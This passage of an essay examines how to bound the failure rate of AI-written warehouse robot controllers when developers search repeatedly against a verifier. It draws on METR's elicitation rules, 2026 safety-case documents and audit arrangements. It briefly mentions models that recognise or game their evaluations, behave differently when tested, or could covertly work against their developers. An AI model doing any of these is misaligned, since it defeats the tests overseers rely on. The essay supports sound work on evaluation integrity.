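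The best reply is that engineers usually calculate very small failure rates from larger ones instead of measuring them directly. If the firm had two independent verifiers that each accepted at most 1 in 316 unsafe controllers, then at most about 1 in 100,000 unsafe controllers would get past both. Testing each verifier on about 950 representative unsafe controllers would be a large but feasible job. The difficulty is again independence, because multiplying the two rates assumes it and the firm would need separate evidence for it.

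Theory can also help. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But there is no comparable theory of how simulators go wrong, let alone how advanced AI systems do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, has a more basic objection to guarantees based on a world model: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, and thinks about verification in terms of the gaps between what people want, what they specify, what they build and what actually happens. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or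 wouldn't be a problem.

Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their output safe for humans. Nobody has a world model for that, since biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does. He wants verification in a portfolio of methods, but he objects to papers that claim too much for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues weaken the guarantee to allow for errors in the world model. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is less convincing here, because an accurate model inside a future AI system does not help a firm that has to certify a robot this year.

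Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right that the problem moves. In the warehouse argument it moves into P1, because ε includes every way in which the simulator differs from a real floor, and counting trials can't measure that difference. But the argument adds to threat modelling by setting how unlikely an unnoticed fault has to be. After a search with 3,200 possible results and no final check, ε must be below 1 in 320,000. Threat modelling is then a good way to support P1, for example by listing grip, tyre wear and heavy loads as possible faults and measuring each on a real floor.

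Any numerical guarantee also depends on premises that may be false. If each of the four premises has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 4%, which is above the regulator's limit whatever value the formula gives. Calculating the bound more precisely does not reduce that chance.

A separate layer of protection can limit the risk from a failed premise. If the final check still stops 49 in 50 unsafe controllers when a premise fails, a 4% chance of that failure adds at most 0.08 percentage points to the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes combining several layers of protection for a similar reason, so that when one fails, others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. The warehouse firm would have to argue that whatever made the premise false didn't also make the final check less effective.

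### Candidates from outside the base distribution

The objection that engineers work from insight rather than random draws also applies to P2, and the mismatch is worse for many AI models. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist criticises a model's system card (the safety report published with it) for describing a process that runs the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and uses the results to guide training. The developer apparently continues until enough of the evaluations pass, then releases that snapshot. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, so it is no longer clear that passing is evidence of good behaviour. A training process that repeatedly responds to scores can use up the ten bits in the firm's ledger almost at once.

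A single correction has the same effect on a smaller scale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted two models' refusal boundaries after tests showed that they had become easier to manipulate. The repair was sensible, and Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting it. But each repaired model is a new candidate built in response to a score, so passing the same tests would be slightly weaker evidence of safety than before.

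The firm can write the base distribution as a script that contains the prompt templates, the permitted range of each setting and a rule for choosing seeds. Anyone can then run the script to draw another controller. If the engineers depart from the script because of a score, they record the question they asked and the number of possible answers.

This won't work for a controller trained directly on the simulator's score, because nobody can write out the possible answers. In that case, the firm should drop the 2^B·ε claim and rely on a check that was not used in training.

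### Making the total knowable

P3 requires the firm to show that there were no trials beyond those it counted, which it can't prove. The firm also has an incentive to underreport. For the same search, a firm that files only its 40 runs gets a bound of 0.04%, while a firm that honestly reports 400 trials and three steering answers gets 3.2%.

A regulator can reverse the incentive to keep poor records by assuming the worst where records are missing. The default count could be the largest number of trials the firm could have run with the computing it paid for. The firm could lower that count by producing logs that show it ran fewer.

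Limiting the search in advance is easier still. An assessor can run the simulator as a service and cap the number of queries. The warehouse firm is limited to 1,000 possible results, and every yes/no answer that steers the search halves the number of controllers it can try. It could have 500 controllers and one answer, 125 controllers and three answers, or 31 controllers and five answers. A firm whose engineers already have good ideas might choose the first option, and one exploring an unfamiliar design might prefer the last.

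Coarse answers, such as a bare "pass" or "fail" or the limited feedback that Thresholdout gives, make the allowance go further.

The firm can also preregister its search, as Vaccaro recommends for experiments on AI agents. Before scoring any controller, it files the script, the number of controllers, the rule for choosing a winner and what it will do after each possible result. The assessor can then count every controller the plan could lead to. A good plan also specifies how much each unplanned change will add to the count, because engineers who discover something important halfway through should be able to use it.

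Engineers will still want their own simulator for everyday work, so query caps on the assessor's simulator work best when different people built the two and the assessor's includes measurements the engineers have never seen.

Where the number of trials wasn't capped, outsiders may be able to reconstruct some of the trial history. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints, evaluation results and records of interventions in training. Those records could show how often a bad score led someone to change the training. But Apollo will be investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and none of the four claims it will assess is about the number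 of trials. Mowshowitz also objects that the arrangement gives assessors less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

### Repairing the verifier

A rule against changing the verifier would keep the statistics clean, but it would sometimes be foolish. If an engineer notices that the simulated floor has too much grip, the firm ought to fix it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which the evaluations needed to change. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, improved the model and then restored limited access.

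P4 allows such repairs. Many of them only tighten the verifier, so that the new one rejects everything the old one rejected and some other controllers as well. Any unsafe controller that passes the new verifier would then also have passed the old one, so the repair can't raise the bound for the controllers already in the count. The firm records any controllers it builds afterwards, in response to the new scores, in the ledger as usual.

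Loosening a verifier needs an entry, since it gives rejected controllers another chance to pass. Many repairs both tighten and loosen the verifier. For example, a more realistic simulated floor may fail controllers that brake late and pass some cautious ones that the old simulator failed. The firm should treat these repairs as loosening, or keep both versions and require a controller to pass each.

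### Development tasks and test tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed practical rules of this kind in 2024. Its guidelines cover elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test doesn't underestimate its abilities. They divide the tasks into a development set, which evaluators can use as often as they like, and a test set.

Evaluators first improve the model's training, prompts and tools on the development tasks. They fix every spurious failure, such as a bug that cuts off the task's instructions. They stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the top five causes if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the test tasks. If the model fails one because it reasons badly about a technical concept, the failure still counts, even if someone can now see how to prevent it.

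Evaluators may correct spurious failures during the test by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and carrying on, or counting the run as a success. This tends to be cautious in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a higher score is more reason for concern. In the warehouse, the firm may deploy if the score is high enough, so the same exception would let it dismiss a collision as a bug. The firm should list the acceptable reasons for a rerun before the check begins and let the assessor apply them.

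METR is stricter about surprising successes. It recommends altering and rerunning a task only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if new tests with people show that the task is significantly easier than before. It also warns evaluators not to use their discretion over which runs to exclude to lower the total score, since a developer would want a low score on such a test. For the warehouse firm, the equivalent rule is that exclusions must not raise the score.

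The guidelines make some of this checkable. A third party can read the transcripts of the test runs and confirm that each failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category. A development score well above the test score suggests that the evaluators have overfitted to the development tasks.

METR does not ask evaluators to count their attempts on the development tasks, where a count matters less because the test tasks come afterwards and are meant to be separate. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week, but it doesn't require evaluators to rule this out. That is reasonable for capability tests, which would never end if evaluators had to do so. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

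### Safety-case documents from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company wants structured safety documentation before any such training run continues on its most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

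Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the measures include reviewing datasets, tuning the graders that assign rewards, analysing earlier runs, stress-testing models and tracking whether models recognise or game their evaluations. In *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the Indian Express also lists thresholds for blocking a model that recognises tests too often, and write-once storage for AI agents' transcripts. Neither account mentions counting developers' trials or limiting how often developers may consult an evaluation.

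Some of these measures would still help with a count. A store that nobody can edit could hold a developer's queries to a verifier as well as an agent's transcripts. Tuning a grader after studying earlier runs, however, uses those results to change what the next model learns, so a ledger would need an entry for it.

*How we measure alignment*, the OpenAI post that describes auditor agents, reports that OpenAI keeps fixed sets of tasks and tracks them across generations of models. When the auditors find a new kind of failure, OpenAI builds more tasks to compare models and test remedies. The post discusses at some length whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but it doesn't discuss whether developers weaken a test by using it repeatedly, and it describes no sealed set. It does report that models with better scores on one evaluation tended to behave better in real use,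 so that evaluation was still informative on average.

Another gap arises when a company builds its product on someone else's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a company called RobotCorp that tries to use an AI developer's safety case as part of its own. The developer presented its case as showing that the model was unable to cause harm, but the case assumed human oversight, which RobotCorp would have had to supply. The paper recommends that developers state their assumptions of use explicitly, as makers of railway and car components already do, and provide a reliability analysis that customers can apply to their own systems.

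A limit on searching would fit among those assumptions. If the warehouse firm buys a language model to write its controllers, the supplier might state a false-pass rate for controllers written from a standard prompt. If the firm tried 40 rewordings and kept the best, it would have to multiply that rate by 40.
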